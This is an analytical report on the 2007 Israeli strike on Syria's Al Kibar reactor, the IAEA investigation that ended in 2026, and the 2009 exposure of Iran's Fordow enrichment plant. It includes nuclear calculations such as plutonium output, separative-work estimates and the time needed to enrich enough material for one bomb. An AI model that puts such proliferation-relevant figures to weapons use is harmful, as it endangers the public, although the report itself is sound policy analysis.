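Israeli planners believed they had to strike before the reactor started. The fuel in a reactor that has never run is only weakly radioactive. Once the reactor runs, fission creates highly radioactive products in the fuel, which bombs could scatter into the air and the Euphrates, less than a kilometer away. Amos Yadlin, then the head of Israeli military intelligence, said the window for an attack would close as soon as the reactor began operating. *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (Shoval and Limor, 2018) describes dozens of meetings at which Israeli officials tried to estimate when that would happen.

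Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, disputed the deadline. He told the cabinet that a careful attack soon after start-up would not contaminate the river, and he wanted more time to prepare for war in the north. He was partly right about the contamination. Cesium-137, which can contaminate land for decades, builds up almost in proportion to the time a reactor runs, so after two weeks the fuel would contain about 4 percent as much as after a year. Iodine-131, a short-lived isotope that causes thyroid cancer, would already have reached about 70 percent of its maximum. The reactor also had less than one percent of the thermal power of the Chernobyl unit that exploded in 1986. Israeli officials who spoke of mass deaths probably overstated the danger in the first weeks, but it was real and would have grown with every month of operation. Barak's plan also required Israel to know when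 the reactor had started and to strike soon afterwards.

Olmert suspected that Barak had a political motive for delay. A commission was about to report on the Lebanon war and might force Olmert to resign, in which case Barak could lead the operation himself. In an interview with Ynet, Barak called this a fabrication and said he had opened every meeting by stating that the reactor must be destroyed.

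The ministers argued only about when to strike, because the Begin Doctrine had largely settled whether to. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced the doctrine in 1981, after Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq. He said that Israel would not let an enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction and that future governments would act as he had. The doctrine is a political commitment with no legal force, and other states never agreed to it. It also leaves out Israel's own nuclear weapons, which Israel neither confirms nor denies having. The Brookings Institution's *Iran: The Lesson of September 6* describes the 2007 raid as a sign that Israel meant to keep its regional monopoly on nuclear weapons. Israeli officials reject the comparison with Syria, partly because Syria supported Hezbollah and Hamas.

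Syria in 2007 could hit back much harder than Iraq could in 1981. Olmert told All Israel News, in *Here's the inside story*, that Syria had received false intelligence that the United States and Israel planned to attack that autumn, so it had put about 300 missiles on their launchers, aimed at bases, refineries and the center of Tel Aviv. Israel could destroy these missiles first, but that would start an unprovoked war against all of Syria, and bombing only the reactor risked thousands of deaths from a Syrian reply. Visible preparations might also lead Syria to fire first, so the army trained only in small units and told few officers why.

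The risk of a leak threatened the plan to bomb the reactor. About 2,000 people knew of the reactor by the time of the strike, according to Doran. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* reports that in early September a journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington whether Israel knew about a Syrian military reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* describes a Fox News request to the Pentagon for records about the reactor, which may be the same inquiry. The risk of publication probably decided the date of the strike, but Israel was already close to acting. An aide to Olmert had told the White House on 1 September that preparations were almost complete.

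### The strike

Israel's security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September, with one minister abstaining, and left the timing to Olmert, Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. The chief of staff recommended striking that night. Eight fighters took off shortly before midnight and flew north along the Mediterranean coast, then east along the Syrian-Turkish border, while Israeli equipment blinded Syria's air defenses. They dropped 17 tons of explosives between 12:40 and 12:53 a.m., by Makovsky's account, or 24 tons by Ynet's. The bombs destroyed the reactor and killed at least ten workers, perhaps as many as three dozen. All the aircraft returned.

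### How silence was meant to prevent a war

Israel had planned in advance not to claim the attack. Psychologists who had studied Assad for years told the Israeli army that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming the strike. Israeli officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". Assad also had his own reasons to hide what had happened, because he had broken his safeguards obligations and then failed to protect the secret site. Olmert said that only five people in Syria knew of the reactor, and that Assad told even his defense minister that Israel had bombed a deserted factory.

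For the same reason, the Israelis chose a small raid over the larger air attack they had also planned. Afterwards they briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders to say nothing in public. Olmert flew to Moscow to brief Russia. He also asked Bush for total secrecy, and Bush agreed.

Syria first announced that its air defenses had driven off Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions on empty land. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to respond, but it never did. Olmert credited Israel's silence about the strike for this restraint, but he also thought Assad knew that Israel would destroy his army and government in a war. Both probably mattered, but the events do not show how much each contributed.

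Olmert had wanted the United States to bomb the reactor and announce the strike as a warning to Iran. Because nobody acknowledged Israel's strike, it could not openly serve as that warning. The silence also protected North Korea, which had helped Syria. Cheney wanted to expose that help, but Rice argued for silence to save her talks with North Korea, and she prevailed.

By April 2008 the reasons for secrecy had weakened. The risk of Syrian retaliation had fallen, and details of the strike were leaking. Members of the congressional intelligence committees were angry that the administration had not briefed them, and officials were still arguing over whether to reveal North Korea's role. Bush asked Olmert for permission to tell Congress, and Olmert gave way. The administration briefed Congress and reporters on 24 April. Five days later Bush said he had also wanted to show North Korea how much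 the United States knew, and to press it for a full account of its nuclear activities, including its help to other countries. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018.

### Why the reaction was milder than in 1981

In June 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Osirak. The United States voted for the resolution and held back four F-16 fighters that Israel had ordered. After Israel bombed Al Kibar in 2007, the council adopted no resolution, and few governments criticized Israel even after the United States published its evidence.

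Three differences from the Osirak strike help explain the milder reaction. Begin publicly claimed that strike, while Olmert said nothing about Al Kibar. Iraq denounced the attack on its reactor, but Syria could hardly demand condemnation while denying that a reactor had existed. Osirak was also a declared reactor under IAEA inspection, and the Security Council condemned the attack partly as a threat to the inspection system, which had never covered Al Kibar. The milder reaction is therefore weak evidence that governments had become more willing to accept preventive strikes.

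Governments were equally slow to press Syria. Hibbs explains that many IAEA members saw no urgency once Israel had destroyed the building, and that some did not want to draw attention away from Iran. The United States, Israel and European governments hoped to separate Syria from Iran, and Israel was negotiating with Assad. Neither the United States nor Israel gave the inspectors significant help in the first six months after the strike.

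## How was the reactor proved after it had been destroyed?

The IAEA had to investigate the site after Syria had cleared it, because other governments shared their information only in April 2008. In the seven weeks after the strike, workers removed a significant part of the equipment and material, then demolished and buried the rest, according to the IAEA's 2011 report. NTI adds that they also bulldozed much of a neighboring hill over the remains and put up a new building on top.

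ElBaradei had doubted the first reports that the building was a reactor. Syria denied the charge and pointed to the false American claims about Iraq's weapons. The agency therefore needed its own evidence as well as the photographs the United States had released.

### The visit of June 2008

Syria let inspectors visit Al Kibar once, on 23 June 2008. Syrian officials told them that the building had been for missiles. They said it could not have been a reactor because the area lacked reliable electricity, and Syria lacked trained staff and large amounts of treated water. But the inspectors saw electrical equipment on the site and water pumps that were all running.

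Inspectors also took environmental samples. Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles on surfaces and in soil, and a laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so an empty site can still yield evidence. The samples from Al Kibar contained graphite, stainless steel and particles of natural uranium. The uranium had been chemically processed, so it had not come from the local soil.

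The first analysis found only three particles, according to an unnamed source cited by Arms Control Wonk (2008). The source called this a significant level of contamination and said the IAEA thought the particles probably came from reactor fuel. Further analysis found more.

Syria claimed that the particles came from the missiles that destroyed the building. Some armor-piercing weapons contain uranium, but it is normally depleted, with a uranium-235 share well below the natural 0.7 percent. The IAEA judged from the particles' shape and distribution that there was a "low probability" that they came from munitions. Syria offered no documents to support its claim, and Israel gave the IAEA no information about its weapons.

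The uranium particles did not prove that the building was a reactor. According to the American account, no fuel had ever entered the building, and the IAEA could not determine where the particles had come from. People or equipment might have carried dust from a place where Syria handled fuel, but in 2008 nobody had found such a place.

After the visit, the IAEA asked to return, to see the debris and the building's plans, and to inspect three other locations that might be connected with the reactor. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, identified these as Masyaf, Marj as-Sultan and Iskandariyah. Syria refused all the requests, and in August 2009 it stopped responding to them.

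Syria eventually cooperated on a smaller matter. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found particles of undeclared uranium at Syria's small research reactor near Damascus. Syria's first explanations did not match the samples, so it offered another, involving uranium from a plant at Homs. Inspectors visited Homs in April 2011, took samples, and found nothing that contradicted the new account. The IAEA then went back to handling the matter through routine inspections. Syria could have tried to clear up the questions about Al Kibar in the same way.

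### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

In May 2011 the agency published its assessment of the destroyed building. It relied on several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | Where the IAEA got it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size and shape of the building | Commercial satellite images | Added walls and roof sections hid the original outline |
| Internal layout exposed by the bombs | Images from two member states and a radar image the IAEA bought | The radar image had limited resolution |
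| Water supply | Satellite images and the inspectors' visit | Syria had rearranged the pipes before the visit |
| Uranium particles | The inspectors' samples | Their origin was unknown |
| Graphite and stainless steel | The inspectors' samples | The graphite particles were too small for a purity test, and the steel has other uses |

The exposed interior appeared to include a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. These are the main parts of a gas-graphite reactor, and the building's dimensions were similar to Yongbyon's.

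The water supply was especially hard for Syria to explain. A reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat needs roughly 0.6 cubic meters of river water a second for cooling if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. The pumps at the site could move enough water to carry away that much heat, and a missile building would not have needed so much. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometers to the east, but before the strike no pipe connected them to it. After the strike, Syria removed sections of the pipe that had returned water to the river and laid a new pipe towards the treatment plant.

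Syria's purchases also raised suspicion. Between 2002 and 2006 its Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves concrete as a radiation shield. Syria said the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The commission stopped the deliveries after the strike. The IAEA concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

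Much of this evidence did not depend on trusting Israel or the United States. The agency had its own samples, radar image and observations of the pumps, and it could buy satellite images from before the strike. It gave the photographs of the reactor vessel a modest role, finding them "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the vessel's dimensions. A forger would have had to match evidence from several independent sources.

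The agency still wrote "very likely" because Syria had removed or buried most of the evidence that could have settled the question. It did not assess the three other locations.

### The Board's finding and the years without answers

On 9 June 2011 the Board of Governors found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. The resolution said that Syria had built a reactor without declaring it and had failed to provide the design information. The United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011) passed the finding to the Security Council, where Russia and China each had a veto. The Council took no measures.

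The civil war soon gave Syria another reason to delay. In February 2012 it told the IAEA that it would reply in detail later because of the security situation. Syria still had not settled the questions about the four sites when Grossi, by then the IAEA's head, wrote to its foreign minister in August 2023.

In the meantime, nobody outside the former program seemed to know where the reactor's fuel was, or whether it existed. In January 2013 the Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that no one searching for the fuel was known to have seen any. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that about 50 tonnes of natural uranium might be missing. Islamic State fighters held the area around the reactor from 2015 to 2017, which raised the fear that they had obtained some of the uranium.

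### From samples to 73 tonnes of uranium

The standstill ended while Assad was still in power. Grossi met him in Damascus in March 2024, and in late June inspectors visited two of the three related locations and took samples. They sampled the third later that year.

*U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, 2026) and *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) place the 2024 sampling at the reactor itself. The IAEA's August 2024 report contradicts them. It describes samples from the related locations and lists Al Kibar among the places the agency was watching through satellite images and other open sources.

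Assad fell in December 2024. Shetty (2025) reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* that Grossi presented the results in June 2025 to the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, who granted inspectors unrestricted access. One of the three locations had yielded a significant number of processed natural uranium particles. Some were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making metal fuel. Stricker and Sharawi (2026) identify the location in *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* as Marj as-Sultan.

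On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared. Grossi and his inspectors went there in August. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the hidden material, and found boxes scattered about. The agency verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes were in finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

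Inspectors found microscopic particles in the 2024 samples and found the store of metal two years later. Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* dates the discovery of the metal to August 2024, but that cannot be right, because Assad was still in power then and Syria did not declare the site until 2026.

Syria said it had acted on its own initiative, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), but it may also have been under pressure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a secret American-brokered deal over Site 99, where Israeli officials said the Assad government had stored material from the reactor project. Stricker and Sharawi write that Israel had warned it would bomb the site if the material stayed. Site 99 may be the store that Syria declared, but an American official told Axios that the material there included yellowcake (uranium ore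 concentrate), whereas the IAEA verified metal.

Syria began excavating the reactor while IAEA inspectors monitored the work. On 29 August the inspectors examined the uncovered cooling infrastructure and found it consistent with a reactor. Grossi thought it "very possible" that the Syrians had set off explosions there after the Israeli strike to hinder any investigation, according to *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026).

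### How the fuel compares with Yongbyon's

The Saudi newspaper Okaz's *تقرير سري لـ«الذرية»: بنية دير الزور السورية تتوافق مع مفاعل نووي* gives the number of rods as 8,808. The usual public estimate for one core load at Yongbyon is about 8,000 rods containing 50 tonnes of uranium.

| | Syrian store | One Yongbyon core |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel rods | 8,808 | About 8,000 |
| Uranium in the rods | About 55 tonnes | About 50 tonnes |
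| Uranium per rod | About 6.2 kg | About 6.2 kg |

The Syrian stock is therefore about a tenth larger than a Yongbyon load, but the Syrian reactor was also slightly larger. Yongbyon holds about ten rods in each fuel channel. If Syria had used the same arrangement in the 843 channels that the IAEA estimated, a full core would have needed 8,430 rods, nearly 400 fewer than the store held.

If the reactor had run at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, each tonne of fuel would have produced about 136 megawatt-days of heat a year. Fuel of this type can stay in a reactor until it has produced several hundred megawatt-days per tonne, so one load of fuel could have lasted for years. After three years the core would have contained somewhat under 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about two bombs.

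The IAEA also established that Syria had made the rods at its own plant, and the 18 tonnes of scrap and waste fit that conclusion. Where the uranium came from is much less clear. The only Syrian source that inspectors had described publicly was the plant at Homs, where they saw hundreds of kilograms of yellowcake in 2004. Unless Homs had produced far more than they saw, most of the 73 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. Britain told the Board in September that it was still waiting to learn the material's origin (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

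### What the IAEA now concludes

News reports differ on how firmly the agency now describes the reactor. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, writes that the agency confirmed the building was "very likely" a reactor, a phrase from the 2011 assessment. In the September 2026 report, as quoted by the Associated Press, the agency is "able to establish" that Syria had failed to declare its nuclear facilities, including a nuclear reactor under construction. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, adds that the agency confirmed the reactor was a gas-graphite type.

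"Confirmed" describes the IAEA's position since September 2026 better than the more cautious "consistent with." The IAEA's conclusion draws on all the evidence, including the fuel and the design information that the new Syrian government supplied. "Consistent with" applies to the cooling infrastructure, which could not by itself prove that the building was a reactor.

Iran still objected to how the agency had reached its earlier judgment, telling the Board that conclusions should not rest solely on information from third parties, satellite images and unproven inferences (Iran, 2026). But the IAEA's 2011 judgment also rested on its own samples and observations. The judgment proved correct, though one success does not show that every "very likely" judgment can be trusted equally.

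Iran had a stronger case when it argued that bombing obstructs inspection. The IAEA had made the same complaint in 2008 and 2011. But the strike caused only part of the delay, because Syria cleared the ruins and for years refused access to three other locations.

The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026 with a resolution from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. Syria had corrected the original breach by declaring the facilities and accounting for the uranium. The Board removed Syria from its regular agenda but asked Grossi to keep reporting on the remaining work. Inspectors had found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited on 19 August, but they were still waiting for sample results.

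The uranium is still in Syria, under IAEA cameras. In August the Syrian foreign minister said it "remains in Syrian national custody", according to The National's *IAEA and Syria hail progress on resolving Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). Ynet (2026) cites an Axios report of an agreement to remove the material from Site 99, but Syria has not announced any transfer. Grossi has left the choice to Syria. Stricker and Sharawi, who work for a Washington research institute, want the material removed because Syria has no reactor that can use it and they fear it could fall into the wrong hands, although natural uranium metal cannot fuel a bomb directly.

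### What this settles about the 2007 intelligence

American and Israeli analysts were right that Syria was building a gas-graphite reactor, and they had useful leads about the rest of the project. The information that reached the IAEA in 2008 connected three other locations with Al Kibar, and the agency has now confirmed all three connections. One location was for uranium conversion or fuel fabrication. The other two were for storing construction materials, and one of these was also for "planned reprocessing activities".

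That last finding matters most for the claim that the reactor belonged to a weapons program, which American analysts had held with low confidence. The reactor had no power lines, and there was a full core of fuel and a plan to reprocess it, so plutonium production is the only plausible purpose. But the reported findings include neither a working reprocessing plant nor a team designing a warhead. The Institute for Science and International Security said the report did not supply the missing information about the full scope of the reactor and reprocessing project.

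Grossi has described the reactor's purpose with varying caution. He once told the Associated Press that some Syrian activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons" (*UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*). In September 2026 he called the reactor very efficient at producing weapons material but added that "intentions cannot be judged". The physical evidence supports the first statement, but proof of what Assad had decided would have to come from documents or from people who worked for him.

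It is also unclear when Syria made the rods. If they were ready by September 2007, when Israel attacked, Syria could have loaded the reactor soon after finishing it. If not, the reactor would have started later than the Israelis feared.

North Korea's part is also unresolved. The matching weight of uranium per rod adds to the evidence that Syria copied Yongbyon, but it does not show who supplied the uranium, equipment or training. Grossi said in September that the Board had not asked him to investigate the North Korean connection. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, points out that the UN also no longer has a panel to track North Korea's involvement.

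## How was Fordow exposed, and had Iran broken a rule?

Western intelligence agencies watched Iran dig into the mountain at Fordow for years before they were sure what the tunnels were for. They had expected Iran to build a second enrichment plant in secret and had gone looking for it. An Iranian exile group had exposed the first plant, at Natanz, in 2002, and once inspectors were visiting it, Iran could not enrich uranium to weapons grade there unnoticed. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an American official called a secret plant the obvious option for a country that wanted a bomb.

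Fordow was one of several guarded sites that American agencies watched. They had tracked it since at least 2006, partly because of the heavy presence of Revolutionary Guards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran reveals it has a second uranium plant*. Analysts used satellites to look for deliveries of the narrow pipes and vacuum equipment that centrifuges need. They knew what to look for because they had studied Natanz.

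According to *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019), Britain, France, Israel and the United States classed Fordow as an "enigma site" because they could not agree on its purpose. In late 2007 one of these governments saw work there in satellite images and suspected a nuclear use. Another followed up and added information, probably from a human source. All four reached high confidence only in early 2009, when Iran was installing infrastructure for centrifuges, such as cascade pipes and measuring equipment.

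A reporter at the White House briefing asked why the allies had not spoken up years earlier, before the plant was nearly complete. The official replied that a tunnel at an early stage "could have multiple uses", so they had waited until the construction could only be for centrifuges. If they had accused Iran sooner, it could have called the tunnels a storage bunker and moved the project elsewhere. The failure over Iraq also made officials want a case nobody could dismiss, but by the time they had one, Iran had already dug the halls.

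The same official claimed that the allies had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended Fordow as a covert centrifuge plant. That is hard to reconcile with four governments disagreeing about its purpose, unless the early information was a report that some of them doubted until the pipes arrived.

### Was Alireza Akbari the source?

In 2023 The New York Times named a spy who could have provided such a report. The article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts that Iran pursued* (2023), identifies him as Alireza Akbari, a former deputy defense minister whom Iran had executed that January. He reportedly began giving Britain nuclear secrets in 2004. In April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that Britain had a source in Iran and that Fordow was an enrichment site.

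Three Western intelligence and security officials connected Akbari with the information on Fordow. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guard gave a similar account, adding that Iran had identified him in 2019 with Russian help. The agreement between opposing sides makes the account somewhat more credible, but all five people were anonymous, and both sides had possible reasons to mislead. Iran had to justify executing Akbari, a former senior official, and Western officials could protect a living source by crediting him instead.

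Britain has never confirmed that Akbari worked for it, and his family denies that he did. His televised confession is poor evidence because he said in a later recording that his interrogators had forced it from him. According to the United States Institute of Peace, he said they tortured him for 3,500 hours over ten months.

Akbari's career makes the story plausible. He was close to Ali Shamkhani, who was defense minister in the early 2000s, when the ministry was due to take over part of Iran's enrichment work. But Albright and colleagues found no sign that Western agencies knew before 2018 that Fordow had begun as part of a nuclear weapons program. A spy who had followed the project from the start would probably have told them. Akbari may have learned of the site only later, or Britain may not have shared everything he told it.

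The claim that Britain had a human source is better supported than the claim that the source was Akbari. Yoni Koren, chief of staff to Israel's defense minister in 2008, said on the record that the information about Fordow had shocked the Israelis and that Britain's great contribution was human intelligence. The allies still took about another year to become confident, so the source's word was evidently not enough without physical evidence.

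### September 2009, day by day

President Obama learned about Fordow before he took office in January 2009. That summer his administration asked American, British and French intelligence officers to prepare a joint presentation for the IAEA. Iran wrote to the agency before the officers gave the presentation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 21 September | Iran tells the IAEA by letter that it is building a new pilot enrichment plant |
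| Tuesday 22 September | Iran sends the IAEA preliminary design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin |
| Wednesday 23 September | Obama tells Russian President Dmitry Medvedev about Fordow at a meeting in New York |
| Thursday 24 September | American, British and French intelligence officers brief the IAEA in Vienna |
| Friday 25 September | Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announce the discovery in Pittsburgh; American officials share technical details with other governments; the IAEA asks Iran for information and access |

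The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) quotes part of Iran's letter of 21 September. Iran wrote that it had decided to build a plant to enrich uranium up to 5 percent, citing its sovereign right to protect sensitive facilities by "passive defense". It said construction was under way but did not give the location. The IAEA told the United States about the letter, and the three governments then hurried to Vienna with a much more detailed account.

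Obama told Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about Fordow in person, but he had not mentioned it when he met China's president, Hu Jintao, earlier. China received the technical information only after the IAEA had. On 24 September the Chinese foreign ministry spoke against sanctions, and the next day an American official said that China was "just now fully absorbing" the news.

At his meeting with Obama, Medvedev said that sanctions might become necessary. American officials confirmed that Obama had told him about Fordow there. The disclosure may have influenced him, but the two governments had also been discussing Iran for months.

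The Vienna briefing almost certainly took place on Thursday. Obama, speaking on Friday, said it had taken place "yesterday", and his officials also said Thursday. But the U.S. government's written talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, date it to Wednesday.

The announcement seems to have surprised Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was giving an interview to Time magazine in New York. "Mr. Obama is about to say this?" he asked. Later that day he described Fordow as a very ordinary facility that would not operate for another 18 months. He said Iran did not have to report such a plant until six months before it opened.

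### Did Iran confess because it had been caught?

Obama's officials presented the Iranian letter as a forced confession. They said they had "learned that the Iranians learned" that the site was no longer secret, but would not say how. The journalist Gareth Porter disputed this account four days later, in Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009).

Porter noticed that later in the briefing the official replaced "learned" with "believe", which suggested an inference rather than a report from inside Iran. He was right to be suspicious, because American intelligence agencies helped draft another set of prepared answers, the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, which answered the question of why Iran had revealed the site with "We do not know." The talking points said only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter.

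Porter also argued that the United States had no plan to reveal what it knew. Nobody had briefed the IAEA before Iran wrote to it, and an official avoided saying whether the United States would have kept the secret past the talks with Iran on 1 October. The evidence is against Porter on this point. According to the prepared answers, officials had received orders in the summer to finish the presentation by the third week of September. The Los Angeles Times reported that one plan was to confront Iran at the start of the talks. These are the administration's own claims, made afterwards, but the speed of the Vienna briefing supports them, because three intelligence services could hardly have agreed on such a detailed presentation in three days.

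Porter argued that Iran had never meant to hide Fordow from the IAEA and was waiting to disclose it at a diplomatically useful moment. He thought Iran kept its first letter vague to find out how much the Americans knew. That partly supports the case he was attacking, since Iran would have had little reason to do this unless it suspected they knew something.

Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so under the 180-day rule it could have waited until the second half of 2010 to disclose it. It sent the letter roughly a year before that deadline. Fear of exposure would explain the early disclosure, but so would the coming talks. The letter about Darkhovin supports the second explanation. The IAEA had asked for that information in December 2007, and Iran supplied it one day after disclosing Fordow. It seems the government was clearing up awkward matters before a negotiation.

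Both motives could have been at work, though the public evidence does not establish that Iran knew it had been caught. The evidence shows that Iran had, by its own account, kept the plant secret from the IAEA for at least two years, and that even within its atomic energy organization only the most senior officials knew of it.

### What 3,000 centrifuges could do

American officials also pointed to the plant's size, saying that 3,000 centrifuges were far too few to fuel a power station but enough for a bomb. The strength of this argument depends on how much separative work each centrifuge actually did.

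Iran's first-generation centrifuge could in principle deliver about 0.9 SWU a year, but the machines at Natanz delivered less. Iran estimated that they took in 10,395 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride between mid-November 2008 and the end of October 2009 and produced 924 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride. If the product averaged 3.5 percent uranium-235, that is about 2,100 SWU in eleven and a half months, or 2,250 a year. With roughly 4,000 machines running, each delivered about 0.55 SWU a year.

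| | 0.9 SWU per machine | 0.55 SWU per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 3,000 machines | 2,700 SWU a year | 1,650 SWU a year |
| Share of a large reactor's yearly need (100,000 SWU) | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Time to enrich for one bomb from natural uranium (5,400 SWU) | 2 years | 3.3 years |
| Time to enrich for one bomb from 3.67% uranium (1,450 SWU) | 6 to 7 months | 10 to 11 months |

This half of the argument is strong. At either rate, Fordow would have needed decades to produce one year's fuel for a large reactor. The American government reached a similar conclusion by comparing Fordow with Natanz, which Iran had designed for 54,000 centrifuges to keep the Bushehr power reactor supplied.

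The other half depends on what Iran would have fed into the plant. The American estimate of about one weapon's worth a year fits a plant fed with low-enriched uranium but not one fed with natural uranium. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, used the performance of the centrifuges at Natanz and concluded that Fordow was poorly sized for a bomb program too. She and Ivan Oelrich thought it might be one of several planned plants. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment*, rejected her conclusion about its size, and their institute put the possible output at up to twice the federation's figure, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). The starting material matters more than this dispute, because it changes the time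 needed to produce a weapon's worth by a factor of nearly four.

Fordow would have needed about 840 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent for one bomb, or 1,240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. Iran had made 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched hexafluoride at Natanz by the end of October 2009. That was enough, but the material was under IAEA seals and cameras.

Iran said Fordow was a reserve. In a letter of 28 October 2009, it told the IAEA that Natanz was among the targets threatened with military attack, and that its atomic energy organization had therefore asked for a protected site where enrichment could continue if Natanz was bombed. Fordow's size is consistent with this explanation. Natanz was designed for 54,000 centrifuges, but only 3,936 were enriching uranium on 2 November 2009. A reserve of 3,000 could have replaced about three quarters of those, although neither number of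 centrifuges could have kept a power reactor supplied.

The explanation that Fordow was a reserve does not exclude a military purpose, because a protected plant that no inspector visits can preserve civilian enrichment after an air attack or finish the enrichment for a bomb. Obama went further than the technical evidence when he said, in the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), that the size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program". His intelligence agencies wrote in their prepared answers that Iran could use the plant for centrifuge research or configure it to make weapons-grade uranium. They believed the civilian atomic energy organization ran it, and they still judged that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003.

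### What the archive adds

In early 2018 Israeli agents seized a large collection of Iranian nuclear documents from a building in Tehran. The documents concern the Amad Plan, a program under which Iran intended to build five nuclear weapons in the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues studied the documents that Israel released or described to them and found Fordow under the name Al Ghadir.

A photograph in the archive, taken in 2004 or earlier, shows buildings that match the support area at Fordow. Tunnel drawings match the position of the entrances. They show a main hall 250 meters long and 13 meters wide, and traps to catch blast and debris from bombs. So Iran had designed the site to withstand air attack years before the threats of 2007.

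The evidence for a military purpose comes from three other documents:

- A draft agreement, which the Israelis date to about 2001, transfers the task of enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent from Iran's atomic energy organization to its Defense Ministry. The organization would supply the 3 percent material.
- An early floor plan has room for 18 cascades, or about 3,000 centrifuges, in groups of six, six, four and two. Shrinking groups of this kind suit a plant that enriches low-enriched uranium to weapons grade in steps, because less material remains at each step.
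- Another document gives the plant's output as 45 kilograms a year of weapons-grade uranium hexafluoride. That contains about 30 kilograms of uranium, enough for one or two bombs.

The last figure is technically realistic. If the plant started from uranium enriched to 3 percent and left 0.7 percent in the waste, it would need about 1,800 SWU a year, or 0.6 per machine, close to what Natanz later achieved. The planners also chose the starting material that made a plant of this size useful for weapons.

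The archive has limits as evidence. Israel opposed the nuclear deal with Iran and chose which documents to show. The agreement is an undated draft, and Iran denies ever designing the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium. But the drawings match tunnels visible in old satellite images, and the planned number of centrifuges matches what inspectors found. This makes it likely that Iran conceived Fordow as a plant for making bomb fuel.

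The archive does not show what Iran intended in 2009, because it has no information on the site after Iran reorganized the Amad Plan in 2003. Albright and colleagues think the military design survived. They rely on inspectors who visited in October 2009, saw workers stripping the pipes out of one hall, and suspected that Iran was hiding cascades meant for weapons-grade uranium. But an IAEA member state has since obtained what is reportedly a 2007 drawing of cascades for low-enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that the drawing was a cover story or an alternative plan. Either is possible, but if a civilian drawing can always be a cover, it is hard to see what document could count against their view. Iran's original purpose for the plant is now much clearer than its purpose when the plant was exposed.

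### Which reporting rule applied?

The legal dispute was over when Iran should have told the IAEA about the plant. In 1976 Iran and the agency agreed on Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out in detail how to carry out Iran's safeguards agreement. The original Code 3.1 of that document contained the 180-day rule. The IAEA found that this left too little time to plan inspections, so it introduced modified Code 3.1 in the early 1990s. Iran accepted the new rule in an exchange of letters in February 2003, after Natanz was exposed.

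On 29 March 2007, five days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified rule and returning to the old one. In Common Dreams (2009), Porter links the decision to American threats, including a large naval exercise in the Gulf that began on 27 March. He quotes an Iranian politician who said that Iran should not volunteer information about its nuclear sites because the Americans might misuse it. Fear of an attack may well explain the decision, but it does not settle whether Iran was allowed to make it.

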